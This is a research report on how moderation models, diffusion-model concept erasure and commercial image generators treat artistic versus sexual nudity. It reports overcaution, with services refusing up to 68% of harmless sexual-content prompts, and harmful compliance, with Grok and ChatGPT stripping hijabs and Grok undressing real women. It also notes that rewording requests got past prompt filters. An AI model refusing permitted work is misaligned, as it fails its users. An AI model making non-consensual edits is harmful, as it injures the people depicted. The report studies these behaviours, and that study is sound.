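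In the third task, Gemini 3.1 identified only 4.4% of the nudity cases that lacked the facts needed for a decision, and GPT-5.4 identified only 14%. InternVL3.5-8B identified 94%, but it also labelled more than half of the decidable cases underdetermined. Its high score therefore reflects a general tendency to withhold a decision more than an ability to tell when context is missing.

The prompt may be part of the problem, since it warned the models not to answer "underdetermined" merely because information could in theory be missing. As with the text-only tests of abstention, this wording may affect how often a model declines to decide. But scores changed little in a second experiment, whose published prompt omits the warning and lists the atomic rules and their relations. Across all subject areas, the largest gain was 5.5 points, while GPT-5.4 lost almost 4. Asking the models to consider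 the conditions separately and think about how they interact did not help consistently either.

The benchmark never gives models an artistic purpose as context, which is an important gap for judging artistic nudity. Lu and colleagues drew 1,967 of their roughly 5,400 candidate images for the nudity cases from WikiArt, but the purposes they supplied were medical, educational, public safety or "none". Of the 628 contexts for underdetermined nudity cases, 358 had no purpose, 250 were educational, 15 concerned public safety and 5 were medical, so the nudity test mostly compares an educational purpose with none.

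The prompt also states the purpose directly, whereas a real moderator has to infer it from a caption and decide whether to believe it.

### The same picture under different rules

The closest existing test of artistic context changes the policy but keeps the image the same. PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard*, has 2,000 questions about 265 images. Each question pairs an image with seven policies, one for each type of risk, and the model must determine whether the image breaks any of them.

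The table applies six of the published nudity policies, some of which exempt art, to three invented examples. The Venus is bare-breasted but not posed suggestively, and the print shows genitals and a sexual act.

| Policy | Oil painting of Venus | Explicit shunga print | Swimwear photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| General social media | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Strict family standard | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
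| Medical reference | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Lingerie shop | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Creative community | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Museum archive | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

The museum policy would exclude many of the prints that museums collect, and it bars swimwear as unsuitable for a museum. These rules are good for testing whether a model uses the policy it is given, because general knowledge about museums would often give the wrong answer. However, the benchmark does not test the museum policy, which the researchers used only to train their own model.

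To measure adaptation, the researchers paired questions about the same image, which was acceptable under one policy and unacceptable under the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8%. People answered 88% to 90% of the individual questions correctly, but the researchers give no human score for pairs.

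These scores cover all seven types of risk. Nudity accounts for 452 of the 2,000 questions and was one of the easier types by F1 and accuracy. *PolicyShiftGuard* attributes this to how visible the evidence is. Visible evidence would help a model find a bare breast, but not decide whether a given policy allows it.

The test also largely assumes that models can recognise art. Three vision-language models voted on whether each image had an artistic context, and fixed rules turned their votes into the answer key. If all three missed the artistic context of an unknown student's photograph, the answer key would contain the same mistake. The benchmark therefore mainly measures whether a model applies a rule about art, and provides much less evidence of whether it recognises art when people would dispute that the work is art.

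### Models trained for safety

On ModerationBench, models trained specifically for moderation were worse at following policies than general models from the same families. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts when it used its own list of harms and 0.24 when it was given Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for the general model Llama 4. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its general counterpart, Mistral.

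Llama Guard erred by being too lenient as well as too cautious. It marked as safe many posts that Llama 4 had labelled "nudity". Those decisions might be acceptable in a gallery, but Bluesky's policy, which was included in Llama Guard's prompt, requires a label for non-sexual nudity.

The paired scores on PolicyShiftBench show that a safety model can detect risky content and still be hard to steer. GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an F1 of 59.2% but got only 3.2% of the pairs right, and Llama Guard 4 got 1.6%. Both models mostly gave the same answer about an image even when the policy changed.

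Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, attribute this rigidity to training under a single policy, since a model that has learned only one policy can do well without reading it. Their benchmark applies five policies to the same images, and the share that counts as unsafe ranges from none under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. They found that safety-tuned models did well under the policy used in training but much worse under new ones, and that some also became worse at following instructions in general.

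Piao and colleagues tried to solve this with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its verdict matched the policy in the prompt. But a version of their model got only 4.0% of the pairs right on PolicyShiftBench, so its training did not carry over to that benchmark's policies.

*PolicyShiftGuard* had more success by training on the pairs themselves. The model gets the same image twice, once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that permits it. Let s be the score the model gives to the answer "unsafe", and let m be the gap the researchers want between the two scores. One part of the training penalty is

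max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)]).

Suppose the required gap, m, is 2. If the scores are 3.0 and 2.5, the gap is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.5. If the scores are 4.0 and 1.0, the gap is 3.0 and the penalty is zero. Because both scores are for the same image, the model can reduce the penalty only by responding to the policy.

The full training raised the paired score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.8% to 72.1%. Without the penalty for pairs, its average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, even though it trained on the same additional examples. Vision-language models can evidently be trained to change their verdict on a fixed image. The evidence for new nudity policies is thin, since only one policy held back from training concerned nudity, and it covered medical reference.

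### Why the results are compatible

ModerationBench and RuleSafe-VL measure different things. In ordinary posts, the picture and its context usually suggest the same label, so a model can do well while making little use of the context. Suppose context changes the correct label for one post in 20. A model that ignored context but made no other mistakes would label 95% of ordinary posts correctly, but would get every pair wrong on a test of matched pairs from the remaining 5%.

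The two benchmarks also select their cases differently. ModerationBench includes 1,000 random posts and 1,000 from established organisations, and annotators found nothing unsafe in the organisations' posts. Lu and colleagues deliberately looked for cases with incomplete evidence, which make up more than half of their collection. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would be wrong on typical Bluesky posts. They are more informative about disputed posts, the ones a museum or an artist would appeal.

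The apparent disagreement about policy detail has a similar explanation. The detailed rules in ModerationBench covered cases that the short definitions left out, such as how Bluesky treats underwear or a blurred sex act. In RuleSafe-VL, the models already had the policy, and the list of atomic rules mostly restated it in smaller pieces. Extra policy text helps when it explains parts of the standard that the model wasn't given, but it can't make up for missing information about the post.

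The matched tests are the better evidence on the line between artistic nudity and sexual content, because a model can't pass them just by associating certain pictures with certain labels. In these tests, the stronger models from early 2026 respond to stated purposes and policies, but unreliably. Newer models may do better. However, none of these benchmarks tests a model on the same nude with a museum's caption and with a pornographic site's caption while keeping the policy fixed. A full version of that experiment would also include irrelevant captions and false captions, which a good moderator would sometimes doubt.

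## What do image generators learn about nudity, and what does removing it take away?

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, so its training includes some of the context that an NSFW classifier lacks. Captions can help distinguish artistic nudes from sexual content, for example by including "Oil on canvas, 1538" or the name of a pornographic gallery. How much of this context a generator can use depends on how its training connects words to pictures.

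### How a caption reaches the picture

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, describe how it learns from a captioned picture:

1. An encoder compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. The software adds random noise ε to the grid. The amount depends on a step number t, and at the last step almost nothing but noise remains.
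3. A text encoder turns the caption into embeddings, c.
4. A network predicts the noise from the noisy grid z_t, the caption and the step. Training adjusts the network to reduce its squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖², where ε_θ is the prediction.

The network can lower its error by using anything in the caption that helps it predict the image under the noise. If pictures captioned "marble Venus" usually show white stone and a bare torso, the network does better by predicting both, although the caption never mentions nudity. "Life drawing" can become associated with charcoal lines and an unclothed model in the same way. Nobody gives the network a label for genre or purpose, so it can learn about them only as far as they affect the caption or the look of the picture.

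Words influence the picture through cross-attention, which Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, set out. Each region of the unfinished picture produces a list of numbers called a query, q. Each word produces a key, k, and a value, v. The network compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

output = softmax(q · k) v

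For a patch of a torso, the weights might be 0.6 for "marble", 0.3 for "Venus" and 0.1 for "garden" (invented numbers), so "marble" would affect that patch most. Other layers depend less directly on the words. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt included the word, while the other layers they examined contributed in both cases.

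At each step of making a new picture, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without prompt + α × (with prompt − without prompt)

Gandikota and colleagues set α to 7.5, which pushes the picture strongly towards whatever the training associated with the prompt.

Some of these associations link art with nakedness. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) used prompts from I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts for testing whether generators make inappropriate pictures. In the paper's examples, the nudes from an unprotected generator consistently looked classical or painterly, and the paper attributes this to indirect style cues in the prompts. The examples are few, but they suggest the generator had learned that certain kinds of art contain naked bodies.

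### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to prevent this is to keep nudes out of the training data. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The company scored pictures with LAION's NSFW detector and kept only those that scored below 0.1, a much stricter limit than *SafeVision*'s 0.8.

The filter removed much more than pornography. Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the data, which made it harder to generate good pictures of people. It probably removed images of women more often than images of men, given the gender gap that Leu and colleagues later found in the same detector. In December the company released version 2.1, raising the filter's limit to 0.98 in the last stage of training.

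Gandikota and colleagues also mention that users complained that the filtering had made the pictures worse, but they warn that the cause is hard to establish. Training the model took 150,000 hours of processor time, so researchers could hardly retrain it repeatedly, changing one thing in the data each time.

The filter also did not eliminate nudity. On the I2P prompts, version 1.4 made 796 images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts, and version 2.0 made 417, a drop of 48%. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* that version 2.1 still produced inappropriate images. Some painted nudes may have passed the filter, because CLIP-based classifiers like LAION's often miss nudity in an artistic style. NudeNet also counts exposed feet and bellies, which a pornography filter is not meant to remove.

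### Erasing a word from a trained generator

Because retraining is so expensive, Gandikota and colleagues edited the finished model instead. Their method of concept erasure starts from a target for how likely the edited model should be to make a picture x:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c given x)^η

Here c is the concept to erase, "nudity". P_old(x) is the chance that the original model makes picture x, P_old(c given x) is how strongly it associates that picture with the word, and η sets the strength of the erasure.

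Suppose the original model was equally likely to make a nude statue and a street scene, and the association with "nudity" is 0.8 for the statue and 0.1 for the street scene (invented numbers). The street scene becomes 8 times as likely as the statue with η = 1, and 512 times as likely with η = 3. The formula would suppress a pornographic photograph with an association of 0.8 exactly as much as the statue, because it has no term for genre or purpose.

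A diffusion model doesn't report these probabilities, so the researchers rewrite the target in terms of predicted noise:

ε_new(x_t, c, t) ← ε_old(x_t, t) − η [ε_old(x_t, c, t) − ε_old(x_t, t)]

- ε_old(x_t, t) is the original model's prediction for the noisy picture x_t without any prompt.
- ε_old(x_t, c, t) is its prediction when the prompt is "nudity".
- The bracket is the difference between them, or the direction in which the word pushes the picture. Ordinary generation exaggerates this same difference.
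- The minus sign reverses the push, and η multiplies it.
- ε_new(x_t, c, t) is what the edited model should predict when it receives the word.

If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the word and 0.5 with it, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for η = 1 and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 for η = 3.

The training needs no photographs or paintings, because the model generates its own examples of nudity. In each of 1,000 steps, the edited copy partly denoises a picture from the prompt "nudity". The frozen original then predicts the noise in that picture with and without the word, and the software adjusts the copy towards a target calculated from those two predictions. If some of the generated examples look like classical paintings, the training pushes the copy away from those too.

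To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers, so that the edit mainly affected prompts with the artist's name. For nudity they changed the other layers, because they wanted to remove it even from pictures whose prompts don't mention it. The edit is therefore also meant to remove nudity from pictures generated by prompts such as "marble Venus", even when the nudity is unobjectionable.

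With η = 1, the number of I2P images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Stronger settings removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ten unrelated things, such as churches and golf balls:

| Strength (η) | Nudity removed | Drop in recognition of unrelated objects |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The researchers also compared picture quality on 30,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. At the weakest setting, the edited model did slightly better than the original. They suggest this may be because COCO contains no nudity. For the same reason, the test cannot show whether the edited model can still draw artistic nudes.

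### HiRM and the claim that nudity is abstract

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* argues that nudity is a more abstract concept than a style or an object, because it often emerges from a combination of cues such as posture and the amount of bare skin. The researchers based this partly on an earlier method that edits only the first layer of the text encoder, which erased styles and objects with little other damage. On 931 I2P prompts, the method reduced nudity from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score on ordinary prompts, which measures how well pictures match the text, fell from 0.310 to 0.273. When the researchers pushed the first layer towards random values instead, nudity fell to 0.75% and the CLIP score to 0.187.

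Their explanation is that early layers hold loose features shared by many concepts, and that the meaning of a whole phrase forms only in later layers. Their own method, HiRM, therefore changes weights only in the first block of layers but chooses the changes by their effect on the last block. One version pushes the final embeddings of nudity words in random directions. The other pushes them towards a substitute. For "Van Gogh", the substitute can be "painting", but nudity has no obvious equivalent, so the researchers calculate one:

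target = embedding of a nude prompt − (embedding with nakedness − embedding without it)

An example of the difference in brackets is "naked woman in the apartment" minus "woman in the apartment".

The next table compares results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID, calculated here for 10,000 COCO captions, measures how much one set of pictures differs from another, and lower is better.

| | I2P images with nudity | FID | CLIP score |
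|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 17.80% | – | 0.315 |
| Gandikota and colleagues' method | 3.78% | 3.91 | 0.313 |
| HiRM, random direction | 0.96% | 8.05 | 0.304 |
| HiRM, calculated substitute | 0.66% | 6.75 | 0.306 |

HiRM removed more nudity than the 2023 method but harmed ordinary pictures more. It worked less well on Flux, a newer generator with a second text encoder besides CLIP. When the researchers replaced only the CLIP encoder with their edited one, the share of nude I2P images fell from 4.49% to 3.23%. The second encoder may still have supplied much of the information.

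Nudity is hard to erase, but the explanation confuses nakedness with sexual content. Posture has a lot to do with whether a picture is sexual, but little to do with whether a body is naked. If the model's concept of "nudity" does depend on posture, it may already include some of the difference between a life study and pornography. HiRM could not use that difference because it targeted a list of words, including "naked", "nude", "bare", "topless" and anatomical terms, all of which could also describe a museum piece.

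### What the tests count as nudity

Other methods choose similar targets. Novello and Tonello edit the generator Stable Diffusion XL so that "nude woman" produces what "woman with clothes" used to produce. They calculate new cross-attention weights that keep three things small:

- the difference between the new output for "nude woman" and the old output for "woman with clothes"
- the change in the output for a list of concepts to preserve
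- the overall change in the weights.

Adding a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero made the erasure more effective. On 142 I2P prompts about nudity, the number of images with any exposed body part fell from 61 to 16.

The second item would let an engineer try to protect "life drawing" while erasing "pornography". But Novello and Tonello's examples of what their method preserves contain no nudity. They are animals, landscapes, professions, celebrities, objects and fictional characters.

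Artistic nudes appear in this research as content to remove. *SACE* (2026) illustrates the erasure of NSFW content with a prompt for a Renaissance-inspired oil painting of "a nude female figure reclining on a velvet sofa", a description that nearly fits Titian's *Venus of Urbino*. *CGCE* (2025) uses a history painting of the philosopher Diogenes, who has given up his possessions, including his clothes. Some test prompts include no request for nudity, such as one in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* for an oil portrait of a woman whose stomach hurts after drinking.

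Researchers usually measure success by counting the body parts that NudeNet detects. *ScaleErasure* (2026) publishes the counts for each part on I2P, so readers can see which parts account for a fall in the total. The table groups these counts for the original generator, the paper's own method and UCE, the earlier method that Novello and Tonello extended.

| Exposed parts detected | Original | UCE | ScaleErasure |
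|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 711 | 288 | 135 |
| Female breasts | 283 | 303 | 33 |
| Genitals, buttocks and anus | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Male breasts | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,042** | **646** | **182** |

Armpits, bellies and feet made up 68% of what the detector counted as nudity in the original generator's pictures. UCE reduced the total by 38%, but the detector found more female breasts and more genitals than before. ScaleErasure removed most of the breasts, but two-thirds of its improvement came from armpits, bellies and feet.

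*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares how much a method removes genitals, breasts and buttocks with how much it removes other bare body parts, and treats the loss of those other parts as a fault. A method called SalUn did worst. It learns what to erase from a set of unsafe images, and the paper concludes that this led the generator to associate the entire human body with nudity.

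Two other papers try to improve the measurement. *VisualErase* lists things that NudeNet flags by mistake, including male torsos, covered people, armour and puppets. Its stricter test checks whether explicit anatomy is recognisable and whether the composition as a whole is a nude. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) checks whether a recognisable person remains after the erasure, since a generator could otherwise score well by drawing no people. Neither measure gives credit for keeping an artistic nude, so a generator that put clothes on every life model would pass both, even though one that produced a painted Venus would fail the stricter test.

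Some researchers use a vision-language model as the judge because it can take more of the picture into account. One such judge, described in HiRM's appendix, gave a nude statue 1 out of 5, the score for the most severe violations, and gave a picture of someone in a swimsuit 5. Its prompt prohibited visible breasts and buttocks and made no exception for art, so the statue's low score followed from the researchers' instructions.

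The effect on rankings could be large. For example, two methods might each be tested on 100 prompts for life drawings and 100 for pornography. If both reduced the pornography to 5 pictures, but one put clothes on every life model and the other left 90 of them nude, the usual score would be 2.5% nudity for the first and 47.5% for the second. A researcher who relied on that score would discard the second method, even though it came close to separating artistic nudity from pornography.

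### Do generators separate artistic from sexual nudity internally?

There is very little direct evidence. Researchers have studied how generators represent nudity internally, but mostly by comparing nude figures with clothed ones. *PEAK* (2026) uses 100 pairs of prompts, such as "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same words without "naked". Keeping the style and setting fixed within each pair is the right way to find features specific to nudity, but those features can't show whether the model treats a naked woman in a photograph differently from one in a life drawing.

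*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion's concept of nudity is closely related to breasts and genitals, and also correlates highly with the words "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy". The link to "Drawing" might come from captions of life drawings. If so, it suggests that art is part of what the model has learned about nudity, but not that the model separates artistic nudes from sexual ones. The correlation with "Toy" is a reason to be cautious about either interpretation.

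Generators seem able to separate style from subject. Chen and colleagues collected the embeddings of prompts that asked for many different objects in Van Gogh's style, and found the main direction the embeddings had in common. When they removed that direction from new prompts, the style disappeared from the pictures but the objects remained. Removing the second most important direction did not have this effect. Nakedness and medium might be separable in the same way, so one could remove the nakedness from a charcoal nude and keep the charcoal. But an artistic nude and a pornographic picture can both be photographs, so separating nakedness from medium would not be enough to tell them apart.

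Newer tools could test directly for the distinction between artistic nudity and sexual content. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a generator's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each feature, they collect the image patches that activate it most. To find a feature for a colour, they subtract the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and look for the feature whose patches best match the result. They then strengthen that feature during generation and check whether the dress turns red. Their main test covers 100 concepts, such as colours, materials and textures, but has no category for genre or purpose.

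The same procedure could subtract "drawing of a nude" from both "life drawing of a nude" and "erotic drawing of a nude". If this produced two different features, strengthening one of them should make the same figure more or less sexual while leaving it nude. Strengthening the feature is a necessary test because, as Xu and colleagues stress, a feature that people can interpret does not necessarily control what the generator draws.

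Another test would be to erase "pornography" instead of "nudity" from a generator, then ask it for life drawings, marble statues and art photographs, using prompts that say the figure is nude. If the nudes disappeared about as fast as the pornography, that would suggest that the generator stores the two together, or that the erasure method is too crude to separate them. If the drawings and statues stayed nude but the photographs did not, the generator would probably be relying on the medium to tell art from pornography.

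## How do commercial image generators treat requests for artistic nudes?

Even if an image generator can draw a life study without sexualising it, the company that runs the generator may not deliver the picture to users. The company writes rules for users and also surrounds the generator with filters that may be stricter than those rules.

### What the published rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no general ban on nudity or on sexual images of adults. They have no exception for art, but without such a ban they don't need one. They forbid sexual violence, "non-consensual intimate content" and anything that sexualises people under 18, and users may not expose minors to sexual content. They also bar the use of someone's likeness without consent if people could mistake the result for the real thing. The written rules therefore depend on consent,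 age and, for likenesses, realism, rather than on how much skin a picture shows or why someone wants it.

OpenAI's filters apply more detailed content policies. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI's September 2026 safety report on its image generator, mentions these policies but does not say what they allow in a nude. If the service refuses to make a life drawing, the user can't tell whether a filter made a mistake or applied an unpublished rule. One user makes this complaint in the title of a post on the company's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*.

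OpenAI's written policy used to be stricter. Brown (2024), in *OpenAI Is Open To AI-Generated Erotica…but Not 'Porn'*, reported that the company banned all "not safe for work" content but had published draft guidance that considered allowing some of it. Joanne Jang, who helped write the guidance, said that nudity mattered to users in some "creative cases" but ruled out deepfakes. When asked about pornography, she said it "depends on your definition of porn", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. The 2025 version of the guidance prohibited outright only sexual content involving minors and allowed the assistant to produce erotica in "appropriate contexts", according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

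In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised erotica for adult users, and some of them expected it that December. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed its "adult mode" several times and no longer had a launch date. The mode needs a reliable age check to keep minors out. It mainly concerns erotic conversations, so launching it would not necessarily change which pictures ChatGPT may make.

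xAI's best-known restriction followed a scandal. In early January 2026, people on the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. One woman told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype", as quoted in Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", for paying users as well. The announcement, quoted in SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), concerns real people and exposure. It does not cover a painted nude of an invented person.

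Google's generative AI policy also emphasises consent. The passages that SmarterArticles quotes forbid content that "facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery" or violates other people's privacy.

Some companies let customers make part of the decision. FLUX1.1-Pro, a generator from Black Forest Labs, has an adjustable safety tolerance. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) set it to the lowest level for a benchmark of refusals. OpenAI offers developers a similar moderation setting. Developers can use such settings to account partly for the venue, since an app for art students and an app for children could use different levels. But a single level of strictness can't express a rule such as "allow life drawings but not pornography".

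### From the prompt to the picture

Suppose someone asks for a charcoal study of a standing nude for a drawing class. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, the request can fail at several points:

1. **Training.** OpenAI filters the training data to reduce explicit material. The generator may therefore have seen few nudes and draw them badly. Other developers also erase concepts after training.
2. **Prompt check.** A language model compares the request with the policy and can refuse it before it reaches the generator.
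3. **Input check.** A second model, called the monitor, examines the text and any uploaded picture together. This helps it detect a harmful edit, such as a request to undress the person in a photograph.
4. **Output check.** The monitor examines the finished picture and can block it.

The user gets the drawing only if every layer allows it, so the strictest layer determines the rule in practice. Suppose a company allows artistic nudes and receives 100 requests for them. If the prompt check passes 95% and the generator draws what the user wanted in 90% of those cases (both rates are invented), about 86 suitable drawings reach the output check. If that check flagged them as often as OpenNSFW2 flagged the censored art in Riccio et al.'s tests (48%), only about 45 of the 100 users would get a suitable drawing.

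Some output checks, such as Stable Diffusion's safety filter, examine only the picture, so they cannot take into account why the prompt check accepted the request. If such a filter blocks every picture with visible breasts or genitals, it also blocks those that the prompt check allowed as art.

OpenAI's monitor could avoid this problem, because the company trained it to reason about both policy and the intent behind a prompt. The system card does not specify whether the monitor considers the prompt again when it checks the finished picture.

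An output check can block an image even when the prompt asks for non-sexual content, as a complaint about an earlier OpenAI model shows. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes asking for a gothic aerobics programme with two presenters in black leotards, using a prompt that included the word "non-sexual". The API blocked the output as "sexual", although the developer had chosen the low moderation setting, while ChatGPT produced a picture from the same prompt. This is one anecdote, and nobody outside OpenAI saw the blocked pictures, which may have been more revealing than ChatGPT's. The prompt also called the presenters "girls", which may have made their age uncertain.

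OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. With the larger of the two versions, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, 10.4% led to a safe picture, and 0.52% led to an unsafe picture that got past the filters. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, so the last figure probably represents a single picture. Of the violent prompts, 83.1% led to a safe picture and only 16.3% were blocked. Violent scenes may be easier for the system to tone down than sexual ones, although the prompts may also have differed in how explicit they were.

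Every prompt in this test was meant to break the rules, so, like most tests of concept erasure, it gives no credit for an acceptable nude. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a system card for a newer version, Images 2.6.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

To measure over-refusal, Cheng and colleagues built 4,600 prompts that sound risky but are acceptable, across nine categories. They started mostly from harmless questions that language models tend to refuse. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned the questions into requests for pictures and removed any that seemed harmful. The researchers then kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. They tested five systems on 200 prompts per category, or 100 for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, and on harmful versions of the same prompts.

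These are the results for sexual content:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused or answered safely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 34.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.5% | 16.5% | 39.7% |

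The refusal rates for harmless prompts don't apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble. Still, the prompts were mostly harmless. People who checked a sample from this category agreed with Gemini on 91 of the 94 prompts it had called benign.

Across all nine categories, the systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. Ranking the five systems by their published averages gives a weaker correlation of 0.70.

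For sexual content, the table suggests that much of the over-refusal was avoidable. Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless prompts as the developer version of DALL-E 3, but was only half a percentage point safer on the harmful ones. But the harmful prompts were fairly blatant, and Imagen's extra caution might have helped more with ambiguous ones.

When Gemini reworded the harmless sexual-content prompts, refusals by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 36.5% to 7.0%. Refusals by FLUX1.1-Pro, which relies on a check of the finished image, fell only from 62.0% to 41.9%. One would expect this difference if better wording helps a request pass a prompt check but has little effect on an image filter. But the rewording preserved the original meaning only 66% of the time, so some users would have received a picture they hadn't asked for.

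None of the sexual-content prompts printed in *OVERT* is for a nude. One describes a teenager in a library researching how adult films affect expectations about relationships, and another describes a school nurse with pamphlets on safe sex. Systems may be especially cautious about such prompts because they link minors with the topic of sex. *OVERT* shows that filters in 2025 often refused acceptable pictures related to sex, but it has no separate category for artistic nudity and doesn't show how often they refused a life drawing.

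### A hijab and a dress

In October 2026, the Guardian's Johana Bhuiyan asked four AI assistants to remove the hijab, a Muslim headscarf, from an AI-generated picture of a woman. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok did so. Google's Gemini first refused on the grounds that it could not alter real people without their permission, but produced a picture of her without the hijab when asked to make her look more "western". Anthropic's Claude, which can't edit images, answered that it would not have made this edit anyway.

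ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's reply distinguished removing a hijab, which changes a head covering, from removing a dress, which would expose the body. Grok offered a "less explicit version" with the woman in underwear or another outfit, or with the dress revealing part of her body. SmarterArticles adds that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

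The woman in the picture was not real, so the refusals can't have protected her, and X's January announcement, which covered real people, would not have required Grok to refuse. The assistants were most likely responding to how much of the body the edit would expose. Their explanations support this, though a chatbot's account of its decision may not describe how the filters work. The experiment was also small, and an assistant may answer the same request differently another time.

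A rule based only on how much skin an image shows can miss serious harm. ChatGPT acknowledged later in the exchange that uncovering someone's hair can violate her privacy or religious practice. Before the Guardian's test, a French politician, Julien Odoul, had posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to replace her headscarf and long dress with a sleeveless top and trousers. In January, WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images and found that in about 5% of them, users had removed religious or cultural clothing from women or added it. Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab* reports that a Muslim writer has sued X over Grok edits that removed her hijab.

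A rule based on visible skin also can't separate a life drawing from pornography, but the Guardian's test did not include a request for an artistic nude. A direct test could ask for three pictures of an invented adult: a neutral life drawing, a sexualised nude and a clothed figure in a sexual pose. A service that drew only the clothed figure would be following a rule about skin, while one that drew only the life drawing would be closer to distinguishing artistic nudity from sexual content.

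### Why making a nude differs from judging one

A commercial image generator usually has to rely on what the user says a picture is for, because it has only the prompt, any earlier conversation and information about the account. A moderator who receives a picture of *The Three Graces* can find out who painted it, when, and which museum owns it, but a newly generated picture has no venue, audience or history.

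A stated purpose, like a caption, becomes less informative once people can gain something by lying about it. Suppose 1,000 people say they want a nude for a drawing class, and 950 of them are telling the truth. If the company starts granting nudes to anyone who mentions a class, another 950 people who want erotic pictures may start mentioning one. The share of true claims would then fall from 95% to 49%. A more capable language model cannot solve this by reading more carefully, because honest and dishonest users can type the same words.

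A company could decide whether to allow artistic nudes by reviewing the customer instead of the prompt. OpenAI already reserves the right to exempt particular partners from some rules after reviewing their plans and safeguards. Its published example concerns national security, but a company could use the same procedure for a museum or an anatomy school. This would not help a student drawing at home with no institution to vouch for the request.

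A service could instead base the exception on the picture and ignore its stated purpose, allowing a nude if the figure is an invented adult and the pose and framing are not sexual. Someone who lied about attending a drawing class would then get only an image suitable for that class. Japan's Supreme Court took a similar approach to visual data when it told judges to look for artistic treatment in the image rather than in the artist's explanation. But this exception would exclude much erotic art, including many of Schiele's drawings.

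Neither approach stops someone from posting the file on a pornographic site. OpenAI adds provenance metadata and an invisible watermark to its pictures, which can help people identify where they came from but do not restrict how they are used. People can also post photographs of museum nudes on pornographic sites, so the risk of reposting is a weak reason to refuse a drawing of an imaginary person. It is a much stronger reason to refuse a realistic nude of a real person, because every further copy may harm them.

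### A strict rule or an exception for art?

Supporters of a strict rule can argue that wrongly refusing a life drawing harms the user, who could probably get the picture elsewhere, while wrongly undressing a real woman harms someone who never used the service. The January scandal showed how quickly the second harm can happen when a popular tool makes it easy. In one case, a user asked Grok to remove the hijabs of three women in a photograph and dress them in revealing outfits, and the result drew more than 700,000 views.

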